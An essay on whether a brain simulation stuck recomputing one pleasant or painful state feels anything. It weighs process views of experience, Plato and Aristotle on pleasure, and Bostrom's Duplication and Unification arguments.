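# Does a simulation that keeps recomputing one happy or painful state feel anything?

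## The thought experiment: a brain simulator that never moves to its next state

A brain simulation is a computer program that stores a description of a brain and calculates, step by step, what the brain would do next. Nobody has simulated a human brain in enough detail to reproduce a person's thoughts and behaviour, but philosophers use the idea to ask what a mind is and what could be good or bad for one.

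In this thought experiment, a computer is simulating a person who is happy or in pain. It calculates the next step of the simulation, fails to move on to it, and calculates the same step again, endlessly. The processors are as busy as before, but the simulated person never reaches the next moment. Does anyone feel anything while this goes on? If so, how much pleasure or pain does an hour of it contain? Some people also take the oddity of the case as a sign that simulated minds could not have good or bad lives as humans and dogs can.

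The puzzle depends partly on computationalism, the view that a computer running the right program would have experiences. On this view, experience depends on the pattern of causes and effects among a brain's parts, so chips with the same pattern would produce sight, hearing and pain as nerve cells do. The view is controversial. Someone who rejects it will say that the simulator feels nothing even when it runs normally, so it makes little difference to them that it is stuck.

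A valenced experience is one that feels good or bad, such as relief, nausea or the taste of a ripe peach. For most people, looking at a grey wall is an experience with hardly any valence. Welfare is how well or badly someone's life goes for them. Hedonists believe that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experience, while other philosophers add friendship, achievement or getting what one wants. The stuck simulator is mainly a puzzle about pleasure and pain, because a person who never leaves one moment can't make friends or finish a project.

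### How the simulator works

The simulator in the thought experiment has two blocks of memory of equal size, called state arrays. The current array holds the brain's present state as a very long list of numbers, such as the strength of each synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) and the voltage of each cell. The list also includes a virtual body and its surroundings, so nothing reaches the person from outside the simulation. During a step, the processors read only from the current array and write their results only to the next array.

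An update pass is one complete calculation of the next state from the current state. Many processors share the work, each calculating a portion of the brain. When they have all finished, the program swaps the two arrays, so that the next array becomes the current array and the old current array is used to store the following result. The swap need not move any data. The program can simply change a marker that sets which block the processors read and which they write, and the old state then stays in memory until the next pass overwrites it.

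Programmers keep two arrays so that every part of the new state is calculated from the same old state. Suppose that two cells excite each other. If the program overwrote the first cell's old value with its new one, it would then calculate the second cell's new value from a mixture of old and new values, and the result could depend on which processor finished first.

This arrangement also makes the thought experiment possible. A pass leaves the current array unchanged, so a program that skips the swap and starts over reads the same input and overwrites the previous output with an identical copy. A one-line programming error could cause this recomputation. The thought experiment assumes that chance plays no part in the calculation, because a simulator that drew fresh random numbers to imitate the noise in nerve cells would produce a slightly different next state each time.

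Clock time differs from simulated time. Clock time is measured in the world where the computer stands, while simulated time is counted inside the simulation and advances only with a swap. Suppose that each pass covers a thousandth of a second of the brain's life and takes the computer one second. The computer then makes 3,600 passes in an hour. In ordinary running, those passes give the simulated person 3.6 seconds of life, but if they all recompute the same state, they give the person no simulated time.

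The simulated person could never find out about the delay. Their memories are part of the state, and the two arrays hold the same numbers after a million passes as after one, so when the swap finally comes, life continues exactly as it would have without the delay. If an operator leaves the machine recomputing a moment of agony over a weekend, the person can't tell anyone on Monday whether the agony lasted all weekend, so any answer has to come from a theory of what experience requires.

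### Where the puzzle comes from

The thought experiment arose in an online debate about total utilitarianism, the ethical theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. A common objection is that the theory makes people replaceable. If one person dies painlessly and without warning, and another equally happy person comes into existence, the sum stays the same, and a total utilitarian seems to have nothing to regret. A critic in the debate thought this problem came from a deeper mistake, which was that utilitarians value states of the world when morality is about changes from one state to another. On this view, even pleasure depends on change, because happiness frozen in a single state would not be happiness.

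One respondent proposed a solution from physics. In classical mechanics, a full description of a system at an instant includes the momentum of every particle as well as its position. A photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show whether the ball is rising or falling, but a description that includes momentum does. If a happy state similarly includes the direction in which it is changing, perhaps it is not frozen, and utilitarians can go on valuing states.

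The critic introduced the brain simulator to answer this. Momentum may help under particular laws of physics, but the simulated brain is a list of numbers, and the physical workings of the processors make no difference to the simulated person. The critic argues that the number of steps of experience is what matters.

This reply to the point about momentum is a little hasty, because a simulator could store rates of change along with everything else, such as how fast each voltage is rising. But the same numbers could be stored in a file that no computer is running, and few people believe that such a file feels happy. Adding momentum specifies where a state is heading without making it go there, so the critic's worry about frozen happiness remains.

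The argument itself begins with a formula for what an update is worth. Write *A* for the current state and *B* for the next one, and let *u* be a number for how good a state is. The proposal is that moving from *A* to *B* is worth the new state's utility minus the old one's:

worth of the update = *u*(*B*) − *u*(*A*)

If the person is equally happy in both states, at level 10, the update is worth 10 − 10 = 0. A long, contented life at level 10 would consist entirely of such worthless updates, which cannot be right if contentment has any value.

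The natural fix is to say that the computation itself has value. Each time the computer calculates one happy state from another, something good happens, even if the second state is no happier than the first. But then moving to the second state adds nothing, because the good has already happened once the calculation is complete. An operator who wants to do as much good as possible can therefore skip that step and recompute a single pleasant moment forever. On this view, the simulated person is as well off as they would be in an equally pleasant life with the same number of computations. The operator might do even more good by finding the happiest state the brain could be in and recomputing that, without simulating the life that would have led to it.

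The critic also made an argument about erasure. Each new pass overwrites an old state. If the new state has to be worth more than the one it replaces, utility must rise at every step for as long as the simulation runs, and nobody thinks happiness works that way. When memory ran short, an operator with several simulated people could even justify erasing a young one to make room for a backup of an old one, whose utility had had longer to grow.

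Utilitarians have good reason to reject the subtraction, since they add up welfare over time without deducting the loss of each previous moment. Rejecting it removes the problems of the worthless contented life and the ever-rising utility. But it doesn't answer the second half of the main argument. Anyone who thinks that a simulated pleasure consists in calculating still has to say what happens when the machine does the same calculation twice.

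Another participant asked why a utilitarian should value instantaneous states at all. Processes might have value, while a state considered apart from its context has none. The critic asked what a process was. If it is the calculation of the next state from the current one, then recomputation can contain any number of processes, and the original problem returns. If it is something else, utilitarians need to define it, because otherwise they can interpret the word to fit whichever intuitions they need. The critic also wanted the theory to answer practical questions, such as how often to make a backup and how fast to run the machine.

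According to the defence of processes, a process takes some time, however little, and calculating a next state counts as one. On this view, a backup matters because someone could start further calculations from it. Philosophers of mind dispute whether those calculations would create additional people, and utilitarians may disagree with one another about it too. The view doesn't require that a life keep getting better to be worth continuing.

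That seems enough to answer the argument about erasure. It helps less with the loop, because "takes some time" could refer to either kind of time. Recomputation takes as much clock time as the operator allows, but no simulated time. The stuck machine therefore contains many processes if a process needs only clock time, but if a process needs simulated time, it is unclear whether the machine ever completes one. Neither side in the debate said which kind of time a pleasure requires, and most of the later difficulties come from that omission.

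The critic also saw that someone who wants to maximise happy moments, but sees no point in repeating one, must keep a record of the moments that have already happened. The value of running a pass today would then depend on whether a machine somewhere had run it before.

### Six cases that are easy to confuse

Recomputation resembles several other things a computer can do with a brain state, and intuitions about one of them tend to leak into judgements about another. A toy simulator makes the differences visible. Let its entire state be a whole number below 100, and let an update pass square the number and keep the last two digits. (Nobody supposes that this toy feels anything; it only shows the structure.)

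An ordinary run starting from 2 goes 2, 4, 16, 56, 36. Recomputation keeps starting from 2, so it writes 4 each time. An ordinary run can also repeat a state. Squaring 25 gives 625, whose last two digits are 25, so the simulation advances but its state stays the same. Such a state is called a fixed point. A run starting from 16 goes to 56, 36, 96 and back to 16, in a loop of four states. Playback reproduces recorded states in order without calculating any of them from the one before, as if someone had written 2, 4, 16, 56, 36 on cards and turned them over.

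| Case | Do the processors work? | Do later states depend on earlier ones? | Does the content change? | Does simulated time advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Yes | Yes, each comes from the one before | Yes | Yes |
| Stored state | No | There are no later states | No | No |
| Recomputation | Yes, as hard as in an ordinary run | No, every result comes from the same source | No, after the first pass | No |
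| Fixed point | Yes | Yes, though each is identical to the one before | No | Yes |
| Loop of several states | Yes | Yes | Yes, and then it repeats | Yes |
| Playback | Only to fetch the recorded states | No, the recording fixes the order | Yes | No swap occurs, though the record of past simulated time runs through again |

At a fixed point, simulated time still advances because the program performs a swap after every pass. But a clock on the wall of the virtual room would stand still, because it is part of the content, which does not change. In a loop, the clock would run forward for a while and then jump back. So counting swaps and reading the virtual clock are different ways to measure simulated time, and they agree only in an ordinary run.

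A loop can arise from the rule itself or be forced by an operator. In the toy example, the rule leads from 96 back to 16. An operator could force a loop by letting a simulated afternoon run to its end and then reloading the state from noon. The evening state would then play no part in causing the return to noon, so the chain of dependence would break once per round. A computer with finite memory, no outside input and no randomness will eventually loop without an operator, because it has a limited number of possible states and must return to one of them. For a list of numbers as long as a brain requires, that would take far longer than any machine could last.

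Recomputing a state is hard to distinguish from running the simulation normally at a fixed point, where each next state is the same as the last. If the toy starts at 25, both arrays contain 25 after the first pass and from then on, whether or not the program swaps them. The processors do the same work on the same numbers in both cases. The only difference is which block is marked as current, and hence which of two identical blocks each pass reads. Anyone who says that a simulated person feels something at a fixed point but not under recomputation must base that claim on this difference. The comparison is artificial, because a waking brain's activity is always changing and so probably never sits at a fixed point. But it still gives some reason to doubt that the swap is what produces a feeling.

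### A chain of passes and a heap of passes

Away from fixed points, the swap makes a large difference to how the passes hang together. Write *F* for the update rule and *s*₀ for the starting state. An ordinary run of three steps calculates

*s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀), *s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁), *s*₃ = *F*(*s*₂)

so that the last state is *F*(*F*(*F*(*s*₀))). Three passes of recomputation calculate *F*(*s*₀), *F*(*s*₀) and *F*(*s*₀). The ordinary run is a chain, in which each pass uses the result of the last. The repeated passes are independent calculations from one source. They stand to each other as three photocopies of the same page do, where the ordinary run is more like a story that three writers continue in turn.

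Changing one number in the result of the third pass would reveal the difference between an ordinary run and recomputation. In an ordinary run, the fourth pass reads the changed result, so the error can spread through the rest of the simulated person's life. When the simulator recomputes the same state, the fourth pass reads the unchanged source again and overwrites the faulty result with the correct one. An error in one pass's output therefore can't affect the next pass, but an error in the source would affect every later pass.

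A second test is whether the calculations have to happen in order. Calculating the thousandth state of a chain requires the 999th, or some other route to the same answer. Repeated passes don't depend on one another, so an operator could give a thousand computers a copy of the source and have each perform one pass at the same moment. The results would be the same as if one computer had performed a thousand passes in a row. A machine stuck all day on one painful moment therefore looks much like a room full of machines that each calculate that moment once. Whether we call it one long pain, many short pains or a single short pain depends partly on what we would say about the room.

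A machine that keeps recomputing a state does more than store it. In each pass, the processors read the state of every cell and work out how the cells act on one another, exactly as they do in an ordinary run. If the machine did this only once before each swap, it would be running the person's life in the normal way. Repeated recomputation lacks the link from one pass to the next, and the disagreement is over whether a feeling needs that link.

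According to the frozen-time objection, the stuck simulator contains no pleasure or pain, because a feeling has to pass from one moment to another and the simulator never moves to its next state. Supporters of Duplication hold that every pass produces the experience afresh, so a million passes produce a million pleasures or pains. Supporters of Unification reply that identical passes all produce the same single experience, so repeating them adds nothing. Opponents of computationalism say that a simulated brain feels nothing in any of the six cases, including the ordinary run.

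## The view that nothing is felt, because experience needs time to advance

People who think the stuck simulator feels nothing often argue that consciousness, like running, takes time. If time stopped while a runner had one foot in the air, the runner would still have the right posture and would run on as soon as time resumed, but would not be running during the stop. Similarly, they say, a person in a stopped world would feel nothing until time resumed, however happy they had been when it stopped.

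This comparison suits a paused simulation, whose processors are idle, but the stuck simulator keeps computing. A closer match would be a runner who lifts the left foot an inch, is reset to the starting position, and lifts it again, all afternoon. The runner's muscles burn energy and the foot moves, but most people would hesitate to call this running because the runner never completes a stride.

The frozen-time objection is strongest when it treats pain as a process, like running. On this view, each part of a pain continues the part before it, and a single brain state is no more a pain than a single raised foot is a run. A simulation that keeps recomputing one state would repeat the beginning of a moment of pain without ever producing a pain.

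Someone who holds this view can still be a computationalist. They can accept that the simulated person feels pain in an ordinary run, and feels it again once the program starts swapping its arrays and the simulation advances, but deny that recomputing the same state in between adds any feeling. On this view, a weekend spent recomputing one state of agony would be no worse for the person than a weekend with the machine switched off.

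### Experience as a process

Comparing an experience to a run assumes that they are the same sort of thing, and philosophers disagree about that. The usual terms for the disagreement come from Zeno Vendler, who in 1957 sorted verbs by how the things they describe fill time. Running is a process, which unfolds so that only part of it is present at any moment. Knowing that 9 and 5 make 14 is a state. Someone can know it for sixty years without the knowledge unfolding, and all of it is present on any given day.

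Vendler thought of seeing as a state. In his example, a sailor on a dark deck sees nothing, and a while later he sees a star. Asked what has happened, he answers that the cloud has gone and nothing else happened. A lot was going on in the sailor's eyes and brain, but Vendler didn't count the seeing as another event.

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy took the opposite view in *Consciousness and the World* (2000). Sebastián Sanhueza Rodríguez's *A Processive View of Perceptual Experience* (2016) criticises his arguments but counts the book among the most systematic and radical defences of the idea that experiences are processes. One of O'Shaughnessy's examples is a person who stares at an object that never changes. He held that the person's experience is still "constantly renewed", because a new stretch of staring takes place at each moment, whereas knowledge needs no such renewal. He also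 imagined a being in suspended animation at absolute zero, with everything in its mind stopped. He thought many of its beliefs and values could survive, but its experiences could not.

O'Shaughnessy also made a stronger claim, that experience cannot be described in terms of states. Many other processes can be. We can describe a ball's flight as the ball being here at one time and there at another, and gradual forgetting as a belief growing weaker. He held that however finely we divide experience, we find only shorter stretches of process, never a state. In *The Experience*, he calls experiences "pure mental flux".

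Taken at face value, O'Shaughnessy's claim that no series of states can make up an experience is a problem for anyone who objects only to the stuck simulator. An ordinary simulation is also a series of states, so by the same reasoning it seems to contain no experience either. A computationalist can reply that O'Shaughnessy was talking about mental states, and that a living brain also has a definite physical condition at every instant. The reply seems fair, but it weakens the objection to the stuck simulator. If a series of static physical conditions can underlie a flowing experience, the unchanging contents of the stuck machine's memory don't by themselves show that nobody feels anything.

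Sanhueza Rodríguez accepts that a frozen mind has no experiences, but he denies that experiences must therefore be processes. They might be states that depend on processes of another kind. He thinks being in pain, for example, depends on changes in the body. On this view, freezing would end the pain by stopping those changes. Temperature is a similar kind of state. Helen Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, describes a liquid that stays at 85 degrees while its molecules move rapidly, and its temperature depends entirely on that motion.

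On that model, the stuck simulator looks like quite a good candidate for feeling, since it stays in one state with intense activity underneath. The resemblance is imperfect, though, because a liquid would lose its temperature if its molecules stopped, whereas the current array keeps its numbers when the processors stop. The passes therefore don't hold the state in place, and anyone who uses the model has to say what they do maintain. Answering "the experience" would assume the point in dispute.

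The objector can find more support in Matthew Soteriou's *Content and the Stream of Consciousness*. Soteriou agrees with O'Shaughnessy that conscious life requires events and processes, but he also wants to keep conscious states, since being in pain seems to be one. He proposes that such a state obtains only while an event of the right kind is going on. For example, a person is in pain from a stab in the knee only while the stabbing sensation occurs. Events of this kind take time, so a person's state at a given moment can depend on what happens before and after it.

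Steward describes one of Soteriou's examples, in which an object vanishes while someone watches. The watcher doesn't see the scene both with and without the object at any single instant, so no instant contains the sight of its vanishing. The watcher sees it vanish only over a short period that includes the moment it goes. Steward agrees that what the watcher experiences at an instant depends on the period around it, but she doubts that this has much to do with consciousness. Nobody can be running at an instant unless they are running over some period around it, and she thinks the same holds for loving someone or being depressed.

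If pain works like this, we can't say what the simulated person feels in a single state without knowing which stretch of time the state belongs to. Soteriou thinks it is a mistake to look for the content of an experience at a single instant. In the stuck simulator, the state belongs to two stretches. In simulated time, it belongs to the life that led up to it and to whatever follows the eventual swap. It is one moment of an ordinary pain, and repeating it doesn't make that pain last longer. In clock time, it belongs to a whole weekend of identical passes. Soteriou and Steward didn't need to choose between these, because they were writing about ordinary people, for whom the two kinds of time never differ.

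### Three claims inside the objection

"Experience needs time" can mean several things. It might mean that experience needs activity, so that something has to be happening for anyone to feel anything. It might mean that experience needs growth, with each stage arising out of the one before. Or it might mean that experience needs change, so that what a person feels differs at least slightly from one moment to the next. Each of these is only a necessary condition, so failing to meet it rules out feeling, but meeting it doesn't prove that anything is felt.

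| Case | If experience needs activity | If experience needs growth | If experience needs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Feeling possible | Feeling possible | Feeling possible |
| Stored state | No feeling | No feeling | No feeling |
| Recomputation | Feeling possible | No feeling | No feeling |
| Fixed point | Feeling possible | Feeling possible | No feeling |
| Loop of several states | Feeling possible | Feeling possible, though an operator's reload breaks the chain once per round | Feeling possible |
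| Playback | No feeling, unless fetching records is activity enough | No feeling | Feeling possible |

The claims have the same implications for the ordinary run and the stored state, which are probably the cases most people have in mind when they say that a frozen mind feels nothing. They differ on recomputation and the fixed point. So someone can be sure that frozen minds feel nothing and still be undecided about the stuck simulator.

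The need for activity is the easiest of the three to accept. The stopped runner, O'Shaughnessy's frozen being, and the common belief that a file on a disk isn't happy all support it. But recomputation involves as much activity as an ordinary run, so someone who asks only for activity has no objection to it. O'Shaughnessy's account of how a process persists also seems to fit the stuck machine. Crowther and Soteriou (2017) quote his phrase "temporally repeated sameness" in *Time in the Dream*, by which he meant that each new instant brings more of what has gone on so far.

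The most demanding requirement is that experience must change. Henri Bergson held in *Creative Evolution* that every feeling changes at every moment, and that "if a mental state ceased to vary, its duration would cease to flow." A steady tone or a constant ache seems to be a counterexample, since someone with a dull toothache may find it exactly as it was a minute earlier. On O'Shaughnessy's account, this is possible because the aching is continually renewed while its quality stays the same.

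The toothache, though, shows only that the painful part of an experience can stay the same for a while. The person also breathes, shifts in the chair and gets fed up with the tooth, and as the ache goes on, they remember having had it for longer. Crowther and Soteriou find no very clear cases of experience without any change or succession in what the person is aware of. Even in darkness, silence and stillness, people notice their breathing and imagine things. At a fixed point, all of that would stop too. Some people who meditate or take psychedelic drugs report experiences that seemed timeless, but an experience can seem timeless even if parts of it change. Nobody could notice a wholly unchanging experience going on, since noticing would itself be a change.

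A better argument against the view that experience needs change is that the required change may have nothing to do with the pain. Suppose a simulation keeps recomputing the same state of a person with an ache, and a programmer adds a faint flicker at the edge of the person's visual field. If experience needs change, the person felt nothing before and starts to feel the ache only because of the flicker, which is hard to believe. A defender could answer that the flicker restores consciousness as a whole and the ache returns with it, much as pain returns when an anaesthetic wears off. This answer is consistent, but it gives no reason to think that an unchanging mind is unconscious.

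### Why the swap might matter

An objector who accepts that a steady ache can be felt, but denies that a recomputed state can be, has to argue that experience must grow. O'Shaughnessy gives this version of the objection some support. According to Crowther and Soteriou, he held that present experience must unite with past experience and depend on it, and he compared this to the momentum of a moving object. Crowther and Soteriou give the example of watching someone walk slowly across a garden for twenty seconds. In the last three seconds, the viewer sees the final few paces as the end of a longer walk, without having to infer that there were earlier ones.

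The stuck simulator still has this connection with the past. If the program sticks just as the walker reaches the far hedge, the current array already contains the traces of the walk, and the millionth pass reads them exactly as the first one did. The millionth pass does not depend on the 999,999th, so the objector has to argue that experience requires a link between one pass and the next, which memory alone doesn't provide.

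O'Shaughnessy's remarks about processes and events suggest why the link might matter. He thought that a process produces an event as it goes on. A person who looks at a painting for ninety seconds has completed one ninety-second look. A long ache is similarly one event that keeps getting longer. Recomputing the same state doesn't lengthen an event in this way. If the simulation runs one pass a second for ninety seconds, it starts from the same place ninety times and covers the same thousandth of a second of the person's life each time.

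Steward also mentions the philosopher Barry Taylor's comparison of running to fruit cake. If you cut a fruit cake finely enough, you are left with a sultana, which isn't a piece of fruit cake. Similarly, a thousandth of a second of an ache may not be an ache, and if so, repeating it a million times wouldn't produce one.

The swap itself can't make the difference. An operator could let the program swap after every pass and then reload the old state before the next one. The new state would become current for an instant, and simulated time would advance by one step, but the next pass would calculate the same result from the same numbers. It would be strange if this brought the person any joy or pain that plain recomputation did not. An objector who relies on growth should say that the next pass must read what the last one wrote.

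Under this requirement, a simulation could feel an ache at a fixed point but not while recomputing the same state, even though the processors do the same work in both cases. The objector can reply that each pass uses the result of the previous one only at the fixed point, but it is doubtful that a pain could depend on a link that doesn't change any of the results.

Recomputing one state by reloading it after every step is also the shortest possible loop. If the operator instead reloaded it after every ten simulated seconds, the person would go through ten seconds of pain in which each stage grew out of the one before. Anyone who thinks experience requires only that kind of growth should allow that the person feels this pain. The operator could then shorten the loop to five seconds, one second, a tenth of a second, and finally a single step. If the single step contains no pain, the pain must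 disappear as the loop shortens, either at a definite length or gradually. The objector can accept this and say that a single step is too short for pain, just as lifting a foot an inch is too little movement to count as running. But the objection then becomes a claim about how short a pain can be, and it could fail for a simulator whose steps covered more of the person's life.

Not everyone finds conscious life as continuous as O'Shaughnessy describes. *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* reports that the philosopher Galen Strawson finds that his consciousness comes in separate pulses, with a moment of complete unconsciousness between them. He thinks it seems to flow because similar contents carry over from pulse to pulse. If he is right, interruptions are normal, and each pulse must be an experience without depending on an unbroken process. A pass of the stuck simulator might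 then be such a pulse.

Introspection is poor evidence for gaps in consciousness, because nobody can notice a moment of unconsciousness while it lasts, and James found a stream when he examined his own mind. Even if Strawson is right about the gaps, his pulses of experience might last much longer than a single step of the simulation. The objector could then require growth only within each pulse, not between pulses.

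### Plato and Aristotle on whether pleasure takes time

Greek philosophers had a version of this dispute about pleasure. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates proposes that animals feel pain when their natural harmony breaks down and pleasure when it returns. Thirst, for example, is a breakdown that drinking reverses. Socrates then asks about an animal in which neither process is going on, and his companion Protarchus agrees that it can't feel any pleasure or pain.

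The stuck simulator would contain such an animal. Suppose it sticks while the simulated person is gulping water. Every pass calculates a state in which they are slightly less thirsty, but they never reach that state, so their harmony doesn't return and they feel no pleasure. A recomputed moment of agony and an agony at a fixed point would both be painless for the same reason. This requirement is stricter than a need for growth or even for change, because the change has to be for the better or for the worse.

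Plato's proposal resembles the formula that values an update by subtracting the old state's utility from the new one's, since both assign value to improvement and none to staying at the same level. Because people become thirsty again, Plato's version at least doesn't imply that a good life must get better forever. But it has trouble explaining a constant ache, such as an old injury that hurts for years while neither healing nor getting worse. A defender would have to find some small, ongoing breakdown in the injured part, and it seems more natural to say that a bad condition can hurt without getting worse.

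In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denied that pleasure is a movement. He observed that a person can walk quickly, and can become pleased quickly, but can't be pleased quickly. A movement in his sense, such as building a temple, aims at a result and is incomplete until it reaches that result. Its parts also differ in kind, as fitting the stones together differs from fluting the columns. By contrast, a person who sees something has at any moment already seen it, and nothing that comes later could complete the seeing. Aristotle thought that pleasure resembles seeing, and that no pleasure becomes more complete by lasting longer.

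Aristotle's claim that a pleasure lacks nothing at any moment is good support for the idea that the stuck person feels something. If he is right, the pleasure doesn't need a next state. He also says that while a perceiver and an object remain unchanged and stand in the same relation, the same result naturally follows. He asks why, in that case, nobody is pleased continuously, and answers that people grow weary, because the mind is keen on a thing while it is new and then slackens. The stuck person can't grow weary, because each recomputation leaves no trace on the next, so a first sip stays fresh however many times it is recomputed.

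Aristotle still thinks pleasure requires activity. Pleasure completes an activity such as seeing or thinking and doesn't arise without one, so on his view a stored state contains no pleasure. An update pass couldn't be a pleasure either. By his test a pass is a movement, because it is directed at a finished array and is incomplete until the array is done, like a half-built temple. Any pleasure in the stuck machine would have to belong to the person's seeing or tasting, and it isn't obvious that a single step of calculation amounts to tasting anything.

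A state can be complete at every moment it lasts and still be unable to last for only a moment, as Steward points out about states in general. Someone who loved another person for twenty years loved them at every instant of those years, yet it makes no sense to love someone for only an instant. She thinks contentment is similar. An objector can therefore grant that a pleasure has no unfinished parts and still hold that one step of the simulation is too short to contain a pleasure.

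Aristotle would probably disagree that experience needs time to advance. He says that being pleased, unlike moving, need not take time, because whatever takes place in a moment is a whole. But this shows only that a pleasure needs no later part to complete it. The same is true of love, which still takes longer than an instant.

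## The view that every pass is felt, and the view that the moment is felt only once

If one pass of the stuck simulator is enough to produce a moment of pain, the second pass should produce pain too, because it does the same work on the same numbers. Supporters of Duplication count a new pain with every pass, while supporters of Unification count all the passes as one pain, however long the machine is stuck.

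Both camps agree that the pains of two passes are identical in the sense that they have all the same features, like two new pennies. They disagree about whether the pains are also identical in the sense of being one thing, as the morning star and the evening star are one planet.

The terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Quantity of experience* (2006) imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom. Either brain alone would be enough to produce an experience, and he asks whether the two together produce two experiences or only one. He separates this from the question of how many people there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, and two people might literally share one.

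Bostrom argues that this disagreement is about more than words, because the number of experiences affects what we ought to do and what we can learn from evidence. He builds his case for Duplication on those effects.

### Bostrom's case for Duplication

If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain to the world, and a hedonist has no reason to object. A torturer could also excuse himself by pointing out that an exact copy of his victim's brain state already exists somewhere else. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that a distant copy could make torture any less wrong.

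Such copies may well exist. Bostrom cites cosmological data suggesting that the universe is infinite, with infinitely many planets. Chance processes on those planets have a tiny probability of producing a human brain in any given state, so every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure, because every possible one would exist whatever anyone did. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that our actions affect which experiences exist.

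Duplication still leaves a difficulty about an infinite universe. If a world already contains infinitely many pains, adding one more leaves infinitely many, so someone who judges actions by the total will see no change. But on this view the torturer has at least caused a pain that would not otherwise have existed.

Bostrom's argument from evidence also uses a universe in which every possible experience occurs. Astronomers who measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe find a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In a large enough universe, some astronomers read 3.1 instead, because of faulty instruments or hallucinations. A reading of 2.7 is still evidence that the true figure is 2.7, because such readings are far more common if it is. Under Unification, each exact experience exists only once, however many astronomers have it. Experiences of reading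 3.1 would then be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, whatever the true temperature, so a reading would give us no evidence about it.

This argument has an awkward consequence for the stuck simulator. Suppose a thousand astronomers each look at a correct reading of 2.7 for one second. At a thousand steps of brain activity per second, they spend a million steps seeing 2.7. One simulated astronomer sees a false reading of 3.1, and the machine sticks at that moment for a million passes. If every pass counts, a programming error alone has made the false reading as common as the true one. A supporter of Duplication can accept this, since it really would be hard to learn about temperature in a world full of deceived observers. Still, it is odd for evidence to depend on how often a computer repeats a step.

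Bostrom's argument also applies to repetition over time. He thinks it would be strange if your brain's ability to produce experience depended on brains in distant galaxies, or on brains that existed millions of years ago. Your brain might then start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state no other brain had been in, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a series of states that had already occurred elsewhere. You couldn't be sure that sticking a needle in your finger would cause pain. If a pain from a million years ago can't prevent one today, it is hard to see how a pain from one second ago could, even if the same machine produced it.

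A supporter of Unification can describe the case differently. If there is one experience with many occurrences, your brain still supports an experience at 10:34. Another brain also supported that experience, but you feel what you would have felt anyway. Under Unification, your brain just doesn't add anything to the total amount of experience. That is still hard to believe about the pain of a needle in your finger, but it is less bizarre than the idea that your brain keeps switching off.

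### When one computation becomes two

If copying a brain doubles its experience, the second experience must appear at some point. Bostrom looks for that point by imagining a simulated mind running on a computer made of copper wires, and then splitting the computer lengthwise.

He begins with a single wire carrying a signal and imagines a flat surface running along the middle of it, with no current crossing the surface. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation into that position, cuts through the insulation, and moves the two halves far apart. Once he has treated every wire, memory cell and logic gate this way, there are two computers running the same program and, if Duplication is true, two streams of experience.

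Bostrom concludes that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because an imaginary surface can't create a mind, and moving the halves apart only puts distance between systems that already work independently. The current flows as it did before, but a change in one half would no longer affect the other. Without the insulation, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent current around through the lower half. With it, each half would also respond to its own inputs if someone gave the two halves different ones.

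Bostrom applies the test to two machines side by side, not to one machine that repeats itself. In the case of the stuck simulator, the test seems to give only partial support to counting one pain per pass. An error in one pass's result can't spread to the next, so the passes can go different ways and look like separate computations. But they are less separate than two computers because they share their chips, and a chip that breaks during the fourth pass is still broken during the fifth.

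A safeguard that never has to act makes the question harder. Suppose a programmer has the machine record the result of every elementary operation in the first pass. In later passes, the machine compares each result with the record and keeps the recorded value if they differ. They never differ, so the comparison changes nothing. But the later passes can no longer diverge from the first, much as the two halves of the wire could not diverge before the insulation was added. By Bostrom's test, this unused safeguard seems to reduce a million pains to one.

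A supporter of Duplication can fairly reply that a link between two times can join them into one continuing pain without reducing the amount of pain. In an ordinary run, each pass works on the result of the last, which links them much more tightly than the safeguard does, and nobody thinks that the second hour of a headache adds nothing to the first. This reply lets Duplication count all million passes, but it also limits the wire test. The test may settle how many minds are running side by side, but it can't measure how much pain one machine produces over time. To show that repeated passes add pain, a supporter has to rely on the simpler idea that whatever was enough to cause a pain once is enough to cause it again.

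In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a computer that guards against errors by running a brain simulation three times and taking the majority result. He asks whether this creates three copies of the person's consciousness, and whether it matters if the runs take place in different centuries. He leaves both questions open.

Bostrom's discussion of partly duplicated circuits suggests that the answer depends on how much the computer calculates between votes. His rule is that a duplicated stretch of computation yields a second experience if it would have yielded one on its own. If the computer took a vote after every elementary operation, each stretch run in triplicate would be only a tiny fragment of the calculation, and he thinks a single logic gate is far too simple to produce an experience. If each run covered a whole afternoon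 before the vote, there would be three afternoons of experience.

This rule also means that Duplication alone can't prove that the stuck simulator feels anything. Duplication multiplies whatever experience a single pass produces, so if one pass produces none, a million passes also produce none. Someone who thinks a thousandth of a second is too short for pain can accept all of Bostrom's arguments and still believe that the machine feels nothing.

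Aaronson also asks whether running a simulated brain backwards would make it have the same thoughts again. Some computers clear their memory by undoing a calculation step by step. If the stuck simulator did this between passes, it would do almost twice the work, and a supporter of Duplication would have to decide whether undoing the calculation of a painful moment also causes pain.

### Fractions of a pain

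Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. He imagines a simulator built from unreliable parts. A logic gate that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1 might respond correctly 99 times in 100. Most runs would soon go wrong, but in a rare run every part would respond correctly and the machine would pass through exactly the right states.

Such machines could range from perfectly reliable ones to ones whose parts respond at random, and each could have a lucky run. The perfectly reliable machine runs the program, so by assumption someone feels something. The random machine goes through the right states only by coincidence, so the experience has to disappear somewhere between the two. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the experience vanishes at one precise level of reliability. It also can't disappear piece by piece, because every part of a given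 machine is equally unreliable. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls gradually, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind.

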